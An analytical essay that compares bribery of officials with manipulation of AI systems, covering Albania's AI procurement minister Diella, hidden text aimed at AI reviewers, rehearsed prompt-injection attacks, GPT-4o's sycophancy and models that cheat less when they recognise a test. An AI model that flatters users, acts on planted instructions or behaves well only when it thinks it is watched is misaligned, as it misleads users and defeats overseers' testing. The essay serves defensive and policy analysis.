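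A leak at ICLR shows that pressure on reviewers can also rise when their authority stays the same but people learn whom to approach. While reviewers and authors were discussing the 2026 submissions, somebody exploited a flaw in the conference's software and released the names of many reviewers. ICLR immediately received reports of attempted collusion, threats and harassment, and some reviewers felt under pressure to change their scores. Many of the people responsible came from outside the research community, so they may not have had a paper at stake. The organisers restored the scores from before the discussion and gave every paper a new senior reviewer.

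Conferences can hide a human reviewer's name from authors, but an AI reviewer has to read whatever they submit. Every author can therefore try to manipulate it from the first day, whether it writes an informal summary or effectively decides the outcome. A rise in attacks on AI reviewers might reflect easier access, attack methods that take less effort, or the reviewers' greater influence.

Comparing conferences could separate these causes, because conferences differ in how much they let AI do. If influence matters, hidden text should be more common at conferences that let reviewers use AI, and it should have increased at AAAI once authors learned that an AI would review every paper. A comparison within ICML 2026 would be less reliable, since authors had some say in which of its two policies applied to them, and those who expected to gain from an AI reviewer could have asked for one.

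## Albania's AI minister for procurement

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the cabinet minister in charge of public procurement, the state's buying of goods, services and building work. Diella had not yet awarded any contracts. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), Rama said that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and that tenders, in which companies bid for state contracts, would become "100 percent free from corruption".

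Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the European Commission has repeatedly named corruption in procurement as an obstacle. State contracts for roads, hospitals and energy projects are worth billions of euros. Rama also pointed out that Diella has no cousins, which is an advantage in a small country where, as he told the *New York Times*, everyone is related.

### What Diella has done

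Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents. Officials said it had helped issue about 36,600 documents by the time its appointment as minister was announced, according to Particle.news' *Albania Appoints AI 'Minister' Diella to Run Public Tenders*. In January 2026, Jakes reported in the *New York Times* that Diella was still doing this kind of work and would soon be able to summarise companies' bids and assess which bidder was best qualified. Seven months later, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still described evaluating tenders as a future task. None of these accounts mentions a contract that Diella awarded.

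According to Jakes, Diella had not yet begun to assess bids. Jakes also reports that a December 2025 analysis from the German Council on Foreign Relations credited the AI minister with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. The two claims are hard to reconcile.

Diella's first year therefore didn't test whether it can withstand pressure. A bidder gains nothing by misleading a system that doesn't choose winners, so the lack of known manipulation is what one would expect whether or not Diella is robust.

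Diella's legal standing is also doubtful. The law firm Akin notes in *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) that the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18, and describes the appointment as symbolic. The presidential decree that named Rama prime minister also made him directly responsible for Diella.

The government has published little about who supervises the system. About six months after the appointment, Anliker reported in the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* that it was unclear what data Diella uses, who programs it and what criteria it applies. The code is not public, and nobody knows who would be liable for an unlawful award. Critics fear that politicians could blame the software for their own corruption. "The stealing will continue, but now the blame will go to Diella," one Facebook user wrote after the announcement.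 The government says that anyone auditing Diella's decisions will be able to trace them, but as of August it had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

Rama first said that procurement decisions would move step by step from the ministries to the AI, but he has since described a more modest role for it. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that he told the UN in September 2026 that no machine has democratic legitimacy, and that a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person must stand behind every decision that affects the public. Naming a person makes it easier to hold someone to account for a bad award, but it also gives bidders someone to bribe.

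### The investigation of AKSHI

AKSHI, Albania's National Agency for Information Society, developed Diella with Microsoft. The agency manages the government's digital infrastructure and reports directly to the prime minister. In December 2025, SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, placed AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest. No court has yet tested the following allegations at trial.

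Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, some of them in cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews. It cites an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of journalists. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* reports that the case concerns several high-value tenders and that officials are suspected of tilting the criteria towards chosen companies. A blog post, *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate*, adds that the agency allegedly inflated the prices of tenders as well as arranging the winner.

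Prosecutors also suspect that kidnappers threatened a technology entrepreneur with death in 2025 to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. Albanian media put the loss to the state at €5 million to €10 million, according to Anliker, and the value of the assets doesn't measure that loss or the bribes. A seizure order also doesn't prove that the assets came from crime. In September 2026 the accused asked the Supreme Court to release them, Ora News reports.

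Sources disagree on how far the case had progressed. Jakes wrote in January that the two officials faced no formal charges, and Anliker later referred to an indictment. OCCRP, in a more detailed account, reported in August that prosecutors had charged both officials and two owners of technology companies but had indicted nobody. That means prosecutors had told the suspects what they were accused of but had not sent the case to trial.

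The case has grown since then. On 26 August police arrested Ergys Agasi, a businessman whom prosecutors had sought for nine months, according to *Arrestohet në Elbasan biznesmeni kontravers Ergys Agasi* (2026). A month later he was in pretrial detention, and the former head of Albania's intelligence service was under house arrest on suspicion of disclosing secrets and helping a suspect. She asked a court to free her, arguing that the legal conditions for house arrest did not exist, as Albanian Daily News' *Former Albanian Intelligence Chief Appeals House Arrest Order* (2026) reports. By October the former AKSHI director had only to report to prosecutors twice a month, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*

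In November the former intelligence chief faced two further charges, passive corruption and money laundering. Albanian Daily News' *Former Albanian Intelligence Chief Faces Two Additional Charges in AKSHI Investigation* (2026) reports that investigators traced two transfers of €250,000 from companies linked to Agasi to a German company linked to one of her brothers. The investigators suspect the money paid for information and support. The investigation was still open on 10 November.

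### Where a bidder could apply pressure

Diella's own development was not among the tenders in the case, and nothing in the allegations suggests that anyone corrupted the system. The allegations also don't show that Diella diverted pressure onto its builders, because no bidder needed to get around a system that was not choosing contractors, and AKSHI's officials already had valuable contracts of their own to award. If the allegations are true, they show only that a program that cannot be bribed may depend on people who accept bribes.

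That dependence would matter more if Diella began to choose contractors, because AKSHI's staff would then have some influence over road and hospital contracts as well as computer systems. A bidder could try to win unfairly in several ways.

| Point of pressure | What the bidder would seek | Whom the bidder would need |
|---|---|---|
| Tender criteria | Requirements or weights that suit its bid | The officials who draft the tender |
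| Submitted documents | Acceptance of false claims | Nobody else |
| Configuration | A hidden preference, or a warning sign ignored | Developers and operators |
| Override | Reversal of an unwelcome result | The official who approves the award |
| Appeals | Silence from losing bidders | The losing bidders |

Criteria are probably the easiest of these to exploit without leaving anything that looks like an error. Suppose a system scores each bid on price and experience, with a weight w on price. The price score is 100 for the cheapest bid and proportionally less for dearer ones, so that

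total score = w × price score + (1 − w) × experience score.

Company A bids €9 million and scores 60 for experience. Company B bids €10 million and scores 90 for both experience and price.

| Weight on price | Company A | Company B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92 | 90 | A |
| 60% | 84 | 90 | B |

Company B wins whenever the weight on price is below 75%. An official who sets it at 60% as a favour to B costs the state €1 million, even though the software works correctly. Such a favour is hard to prove because there may also be an honest reason to value experience that highly. The suspicion about AKSHI's tenders concerns the criteria, so even an impartial evaluator might have chosen the same winners.

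Any bidder could invent references in the documents it submits, or plant instructions in them as some scientists did in their papers. It could also use a chatbot to study the evaluator. In *Government by AI* (2025), the anti-corruption centre U4 imagines companies asking Diella what a bidder should avoid doing, or what losing bidders did right, and then tailoring their applications to the answers. If Diella could read court records or blacklists of companies, bidders might also use clever questions to learn about investigations into competitors. Cutting off that access would prevent this, but it would make it easier for companies with bad records to win.

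People who supply the system's data could also influence it. U4 warns that an AI system trained only on corruption cases that reached a prosecutor may miss the kinds that usually go undetected. It adds that past punishments may have been unfair or political, and a system trained on them could repeat the injustice on a larger scale. Both problems can arise without a bribe, and an official who chooses the training cases could cause either on purpose.

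Jakes reports doubts about whether somebody could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence of corruption. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, replied that it was too early to know, and noted that the government had not interfered in the investigation of AKSHI.

One concern is that a central system puts many decisions within one person's reach. Suppose ten ministries each award 20 contracts a year, and each rigged contract brings a bidder €100,000 in extra profit. An official who can rig all of one ministry's tenders is worth up to €2 million a year to that bidder. A technician who can secretly alter the system that scores all 200 tenders is worth up to €20 million. If the official would accept a corrupt offer 10% of the time and the technician only 2%, the technician is still the better target, with an expected value of €400,000 compared with €200,000 for the official.

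These are upper limits, since a company that won all 200 contracts would attract attention. Centralisation also makes the system easier to defend, because auditors can watch one technician more closely than ten ministries. Whether the government gains overall depends on its spending some of the savings on officials to supervise the people running the system.

The power to override a result creates a similar difficulty. Officials need it to correct an award based on forged documents, but it also lets a bidder pressure the official instead of manipulating the software. Overrides will stand out if they are rare and the official has to give reasons in public. But U4 also describes automation bias, people's tendency to trust automated decisions, which could lead officials to dismiss irregularities as coincidence. They would then be unlikely to catch a bidder who had tampered with the criteria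 or the configuration.

Appeals are not part of the evaluation. If the kidnapping happened as prosecutors suspect, its target was a competitor who could challenge the results, and Diella's immunity to intimidation would not have protected him.

### The case for automation

The best argument for Diella is that a program that applies fixed rules leaves corrupt officials less discretion to sell. In a separate case, SPAK accused Deputy Prime Minister Belinda Balluku in October 2025 of manipulating the procurement of a €190 million road tunnel, according to International IDEA's *Albania* (2025). Balluku denied wrongdoing. A year later, proceedings against her involved more than 20 people, including members of the commissions that evaluated bids, according to Gijotina's *Balluku në SPAK/ I komunikuan mbarimin e hetimeve* (2026). If software had scored the bids, those members would not have controlled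 the scores.

Diella's existing work offers some support for the argument. Jakes reports that applying online eliminated an old system of bribes for documents and appointments. An official who can no longer delay an application can't demand a bribe to speed it up. But applicants for a birth certificate don't compete, because everyone who qualifies can have one. A tender has one winner, so bidders who would otherwise lose still have a reason to manipulate it, even when no official is involved.

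U4 argues that consistent, transparent rules could make procurement fairer and increase trust in it. It reports that governments are trialling AI tools that look for warning signs in public spending, but it gives no figures on whether they have reduced corruption. The argument also applies to simpler software than a language model. A published formula can compare prices, and a sentence hidden in a bid cannot affect the result. A language model is useful for judging written proposals, which a formula cannot do, but using one brings back some of the discretion that automation was supposed to remove.

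Automation can also leave a better record than a meeting of officials. A complete log would include the criteria, the documents, the score, every software change and the name of anyone who overrode the result. An investigator could rerun an old tender with the original settings and see whether the same company won. This test would expose a hidden preference in the configuration, but not a bias that officials had written into the criteria. It would also require a copy of the log that AKSHI could not alter. Because AKSHI runs both Diella and the government's digital infrastructure, an outside body such as the state auditor would have to hold that copy.

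Jakes writes that nobody can measure how much corruption Diella has prevented, because it is meant to prevent corruption, not detect it. But if ministries hand over their tenders one at a time, as Rama first proposed, researchers could compare prices and the number of bidders at ministries that have switched with those at ministries still waiting. The comparison would be most convincing if a lottery set the order, because a government could otherwise start with its least corrupt ministries.

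## How pressure on AI systems differs from pressure on officials

A company that wants a contract can offer an official money, a better job or a favour for a relative. It has nothing comparable to offer Diella or any other AI system, so it must deceive or persuade the system, or approach the people who run it. Some of the usual precautions against bribery are therefore useless for an AI system, while others still apply almost unchanged.

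### Bribes and deception

An official who weighed only money would refuse any bribe smaller than the expected cost of detection. Let q be the chance of detection and L the value of everything the official would then lose, including salary, pension and liberty. The lowest acceptable bribe is qL, so a bidder whose gain from the contract is V can afford it only if

V > qL.

If q is 20% and L is $500,000, the official wants at least $100,000, so a contract that would bring the bidder $80,000 in extra profit is not worth buying. Governments can raise the price with more audits, harsher penalties or better pay, and many officials would refuse any sum.

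Unlike an official, a language model loses nothing when it approves a false invoice, so a higher salary or a longer prison sentence can't make it more careful. An attacker doesn't have to bribe it and mainly needs a convincing message. Having no personal stake also prevents some problems that arise with officials. Nobody can threaten the model's children, and it doesn't delay applications in the hope of a payment.

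The contrast is weaker for deception, which works on people too. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which 233 people talked to an AI agent and then made decisions about matters such as purchases and personal conflicts. One group had an agent that only tried to help. The other two groups had agents with hidden aims, and one of these agents also used established psychological tactics. Both manipulative agents swayed people's decisions, and the one without the tactics could be as effective as the one with them.

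Models may also be easier than people to influence without deception. A nudge changes how options appear without removing any of them, for example by selecting one in advance. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) tested language models on a version of a task that people had already done, which involves deciding how much information to uncover before choosing. Nudges affected the models' choices much more than people's, and standard methods for making the models' decisions more humanlike did not close the gap. A nudge designed to improve people's choices also improved those of some models.

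Newer models may be less sensitive to page layout. If they aren't, a seller could influence a shopping agent just by rearranging a product page. A filter for planted instructions would not detect this, because the page would contain none.

### People and agents with the same false evidence

*The Illusion of Choice* (Choi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, directly compared people and AI agents. Participants made decisions with help from a language model that looked up documents and based its answers on them. In the manipulated version, the researchers included some false documents and instructed the model to present the evidence misleadingly. They knew the right answers, so they could measure how much accuracy fell.

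| | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Largest loss of accuracy | 50 percentage points | 28 percentage points |
| Corrected their first decision after new evidence | 40% | 93% |
| Suspected manipulation when there was none | 30% | 48% |

The agents lost less accuracy and changed their minds more readily. That readiness helps when the new evidence is true, but an attacker can supply false evidence. Even after a disclosure, only 60% of the people who had used the manipulated system recognised the manipulation.

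The agents' false alarms would be a serious problem in ordinary work. If one report in 100 is manipulated, an agent that behaves as in the experiment would wrongly suspect about 48 of the 99 honest reports, and a person would wrongly suspect about 30. Nearly all alarms would be false in both cases, so recipients would soon have reason to ignore them.

Choi and colleagues call this an initial study, and it took place in an invented setting. The 50 and 28 points are the largest losses, not averages. The experiment also combined false documents with corrupted instructions, so it can't separate the damage each did. An outsider who plants a web page usually controls only the document. The result is a reason to doubt that a person is always the safer judge of what an AI system reports, but it doesn't show that agents resist manipulation better in general.

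### Practising on a copy

A failed bribe can send the briber to prison. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the official reports the offer, and that the briber would pay $1 million to avoid the consequences. Each offer then costs the briber $100,000 on average, not counting the bribe itself. The briber also can't test the offer on a copy of the official first.

Someone who attacks an AI agent can often test messages on a private copy first. Running the email agent in the hackmyclaw contest cost about eight cents per email. Suppose that each test on a copy costs the same and that one new wording in 2,000 works. Finding one that works then takes 2,000 tests on average and costs $160. If a wording that works on the copy has an even chance of working on the real agent, the attacker needs two such wordings on average, for $320. The agent's owner would receive about two suspicious emails instead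 of thousands, so a rule that blocks senders after five failures would rarely stop the attack.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. It lists adversarial pressure as one difference between Claude and a human professional, because many people work hard and repeatedly to make Claude misbehave, using false contexts, impersonation and clever arguments. Anthropic concludes that Claude's good conduct has to be especially robust. For a few absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, the constitution says Claude should refuse even when an argument for an exception seems convincing.

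Attackers can rehearse, so the argument that reaches Claude may be the best of several thousand. That is a good reason for the rule, but the rule suits only actions that are always wrong. An agent that handles invoices has to approve some of them, and an attacker can practise making a false invoice look genuine.

The $320 estimate assumes the attacker can get a close copy of the agent. Companies don't release the parameters of their leading commercial models, so an attacker has to practise through an account that the developer can monitor and close. The attacker may also not know the agent's instructions or tools. Practising on an open model is less useful, since Gray Swan found that attacks on weaker models seldom worked on stronger ones.

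Defenders can also rehearse attacks, as OpenAI did with its browser assistant, and they have better access to the system. A defender who starts first and has a larger budget can remove many of the weaknesses an attacker would have found, but the attacker can still succeed by finding one that remains.

Some attempts to influence officials also carry little risk. A contractor can make a vague remark about future work and see how the official reacts, with little chance that anyone could prove a crime. Compliments carry almost no risk. The difference in risk between pressuring an official and pressuring an AI system is therefore largest for open bribery and much smaller in the early stages of a relationship.

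### One weakness in many places

Anthropic's constitution also notes that all copies of a given Claude model have the same parameters, so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. Suppose 1,000 companies each employ a purchasing officer, and each officer has an independent 1% chance of being corrupt. About ten will be corrupt, and almost certainly fewer than 25. If the companies instead all use the same AI agent, which has a 1% chance of containing a serious weakness, the expected number of vulnerable companies is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none is vulnerable and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are.

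Copying an agent also makes an attack on it worth more. Nobody would spend $5,000 studying an agent that approves $50 refunds for a single shop. But if 10,000 shops use the same agent, a wording that works half the time would bring in $250,000 from one email to each. At $1 an email, the attack would cost $15,000, including the study. The attacker considers the combined value of everything the copies control, so a shop can't judge the pressure on its agent from its own refunds.

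An official can make an exception for one sympathetic applicant without making it for everyone, but a model that accepts a story from one user will probably accept it from others, including people who made it up. Under its constitution, Claude should therefore imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and choose the response that would be best overall. It should also refuse some requests that are so dangerous that answering would be wrong even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

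This concern depends on an attack working on every copy, and it may not, because the copies work in different settings. One shop's agent may have stricter instructions than another's, or no power to pay refunds. Jain and colleagues also found that a successful attack doesn't always work a second time, even on an unchanged model.

A developer can repair a model once and update every copy it runs itself, whereas a government that finds a weakness in its purchasing rules has to retrain each officer, and some will ignore the training. But people who have downloaded a model have to install the repair themselves, and attackers can keep using the old method on any copy that hasn't been updated.

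### Praise, memory and retraining

Long exposure to praise seems to make some chief executives overconfident. Earlier flattery does not change how a model with fixed parameters and no memory responds to later flattery, but the model can change if its developer retrains it or gives it a memory.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had become too flattering. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true or useful. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

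OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One used ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal, so training favoured the kinds of answer users had approved. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

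According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a few testers thought the updated model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI had asked them to focus on tone and style and had not told them to look for sycophancy. Its automated tests missed the sycophancy. A trial with a small group of users went well, and OpenAI released the update.

Such trials measure success partly by counting the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses that the new training used. A model that had learned to please users would therefore do well in the trial because of that fault. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, citing the *Financial Times*, adds that OpenAI had substantially reduced the time and resources for safety testing about two weeks earlier. More testing might have helped, but OpenAI already had a warning from its own testers and gave more weight to users' approval.

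Here the model flattered its users, whereas colleagues flattered the executives. The users also had no common aim. Each was only rating an answer, but their combined ratings changed the model for everyone. In principle, a company could exploit this process by having many accounts approve answers that recommend its products, although OpenAI's explanation involves only ordinary feedback.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to change its training methods and ChatGPT's standing instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy. It also said it would let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials looked good. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, reports that the model still scored highest for sycophancy among OpenAI's models and was at the centre of several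 lawsuits about self-harm and delusional behaviour. OpenAI had meant to retire it the previous August but kept it after users objected.

The episode shows that a single update can give a model something like an executive's weakness for approval. A company's board can dismiss a chief executive but can't restore the judgement they had before years of praise, whereas OpenAI could restore an earlier version of the model within days.

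An AI assistant's memory affects one account at a time. OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made its flattery worse, but had no evidence that this happens generally. The promotional requests that Microsoft found hidden behind website buttons also relied on assistants' memories. Memory can also help an assistant resist attacks. The email agent in hackmyclaw began treating messages as suspicious after several hundred attacks.

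### Tests that a model recognises

A developer can test how a model responds to temptation ten thousand times, changing one detail each time, and the model will retain no memory of the earlier tests. Officials rarely face similar tests. In the FBI's Abscam operation of the late 1970s, agents offered bribes to members of Congress on behalf of a fictitious Arab sheikh. But no government could run such an operation on every appointee, and an official who discovered one would be on guard against the next.

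A model's test record could be far more informative than an official's clean record if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. That has become harder to assume. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits for signs that it took the situation for a test. A second model scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that Claude Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice.

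| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects these figures from the model's system card and objects that the card estimates neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour. The 43% could mean that the model hid bad behaviour, that it took risks because nothing seemed real, or that it made some harmless choice differently.

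For a rough estimate of the error, suppose the model misbehaves in 2% of all audit transcripts, but never in the 43% where recognising the test affected a choice. Its misbehaviour rate in the other 57% is then 2% divided by 0.57, or about 3.5%. If the two groups of transcripts are otherwise alike, that is the model's true rate, which is less than twice the measured one. The error could be much larger if recognition also affected transcripts with lower scores, or if the model most easily recognises tests of the worst behaviour.

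Claude Fable 5.2, the same model with stricter safeguards, provides some evidence about the direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave it a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated 34% of the time. When the task began with a line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

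peralice calls the result very tentative, since it comes from one artificial task and a couple of days' work. Being told about a test also differs from recognising one unprompted. But Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of the author's other staged tasks, and it did cheat on a task with a known flaw from an existing benchmark. Its good results in the staged tasks may therefore owe something to their looking like tests.

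Earlier work supports this for some models. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that a model's covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed its awareness of being tested, and decreased when they added it. But *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, which also altered this awareness directly inside several open models, found that the effect on safety differed between them. The paper notes that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks there are no real consequences.

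An attacker can exploit that second possibility by making a real situation look like a test, much as the most widely successful template in Gray Swan's competition did. Anthropic's constitution, in a passage cheema quotes, says it is prudent for Claude "to behave as if the consequences may be real". If a model follows that advice, an attacker gains nothing by staging a fake test, and real tests give more reliable results.

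Developers acknowledge limits to what tests of AI systems can show. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5's awareness of tests was significant and that the model did not always mention it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a Meta model that named Apollo and METR, two organisations that test AI systems, in its written reasoning.

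If a model recognises that it is being tested, this probably distorts tests of its own conduct more than tests of its resistance to outsiders. A model that mistakes a planted instruction for the user's isn't choosing between good and bad behaviour, so knowing about the test may not help it much, though it can make the model more suspicious of what it reads. A successful attack is evidence of a weakness whether or not the model recognised the test, but a failed one may be weaker evidence of how the model would behave in ordinary work.

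Officials also behave better when they suspect an offer is a trap, and anti-corruption agencies want them to suspect it. A model that is as cautious in real work as in tests would be safer than one that relaxes outside them, even if its developers learned less from testing it. But it would also refuse honest requests more often, as with the false alarms in Choi and colleagues' experiment.

### Remedies for officials and agents

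Organisations can make an attack less worthwhile by reducing what the attacker can gain or by making it harder to succeed. Most remedies for pressure on officials have a counterpart for AI agents.

| For officials | For AI agents | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of gifts and meetings | Logs of what the agent read and did | Raises the cost of an attempt |
| Rotation between posts | Regular clearing of memory | Lowers the stakes |
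| Division of powers between offices | Narrow permissions | Lowers the stakes |
| Approval by a second official | Confirmation by a person | Raises the cost of success |
| Limits on what one official may approve | Spending limits | Lowers the stakes |

Disclosure deters people who have reputations to protect. A contractor may not want its dinners with officials to appear in a newspaper, and an official may not want voters to read about them. These concerns don't apply to an AI agent, and the person who planted an email to manipulate it may be anonymous and abroad. Logs therefore discourage attacks only if somebody reads them and can act on them by closing an account or recovering a payment. They are more useful for finding out how an attack worked, so that the developer can fix every copy of the agent.

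Rotating officials makes a long relationship with any one of them less valuable. After term limits came in, for example, state officials who assign committee seats lost their extra donations. Rotation does less to reduce pressure over decisions that are due soon, as the rise in US aid to temporary members of the Security Council shows. Clearing an AI agent's memory similarly removes planted instructions, but it also erases any grounds for suspicion stored there.

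Dividing authority works best when the deciders have different weaknesses. Suppose two officials must both approve an invoice, and each would approve a false one 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve a false invoice 0.25% of the time. With two copies of the same model, the rate could be close to 5%, because whatever misleads one will probably mislead the other. A model from another developer would be a better second check, although attacks that work on the strongest models often work on others.

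Narrow permissions can reduce what an attacker gains by manipulating an AI agent and make the manipulation harder. If an agent can pay only suppliers on an approved list, no email can get it to send money to a stranger. An attacker would first have to get onto the list, and if a person controls the list, that means deceiving or bribing that person.

Spending limits reduce how much an attacker can gain. If one planted email in 1,000 gets a false invoice approved and each email costs $1, the attack pays only when an invoice can exceed $1,000. A limit of $1,000 per payment therefore removes the profit. If a person must also confirm each payment and catches nine in ten false invoices, the break-even value rises to $10,000, so the company could allow larger payments at the same risk.

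Those figures assume that the attacker has not practised. If the attacker finds a wording that misleads the agent half the time, an attack is profitable for any invoice above $2 when payments don't need confirmation, and above $20 when they do. A per-invoice limit low enough to deter such an attacker would make the agent useless. The company can still limit the damage by capping the agent's total daily payments, because the cap applies no matter how good the attack is.

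Requiring a person to confirm also brings back someone a bidder can bribe, and it protects the company only if that person checks something the attacker doesn't control. Approval didn't protect the user of the WhatsApp assistant. Choi and colleagues' results suggest that an employee may also approve a false invoice after reading only the agent's summary of it. It would be safer to call the supplier at a number from the company's own records instead of the one on the invoice.
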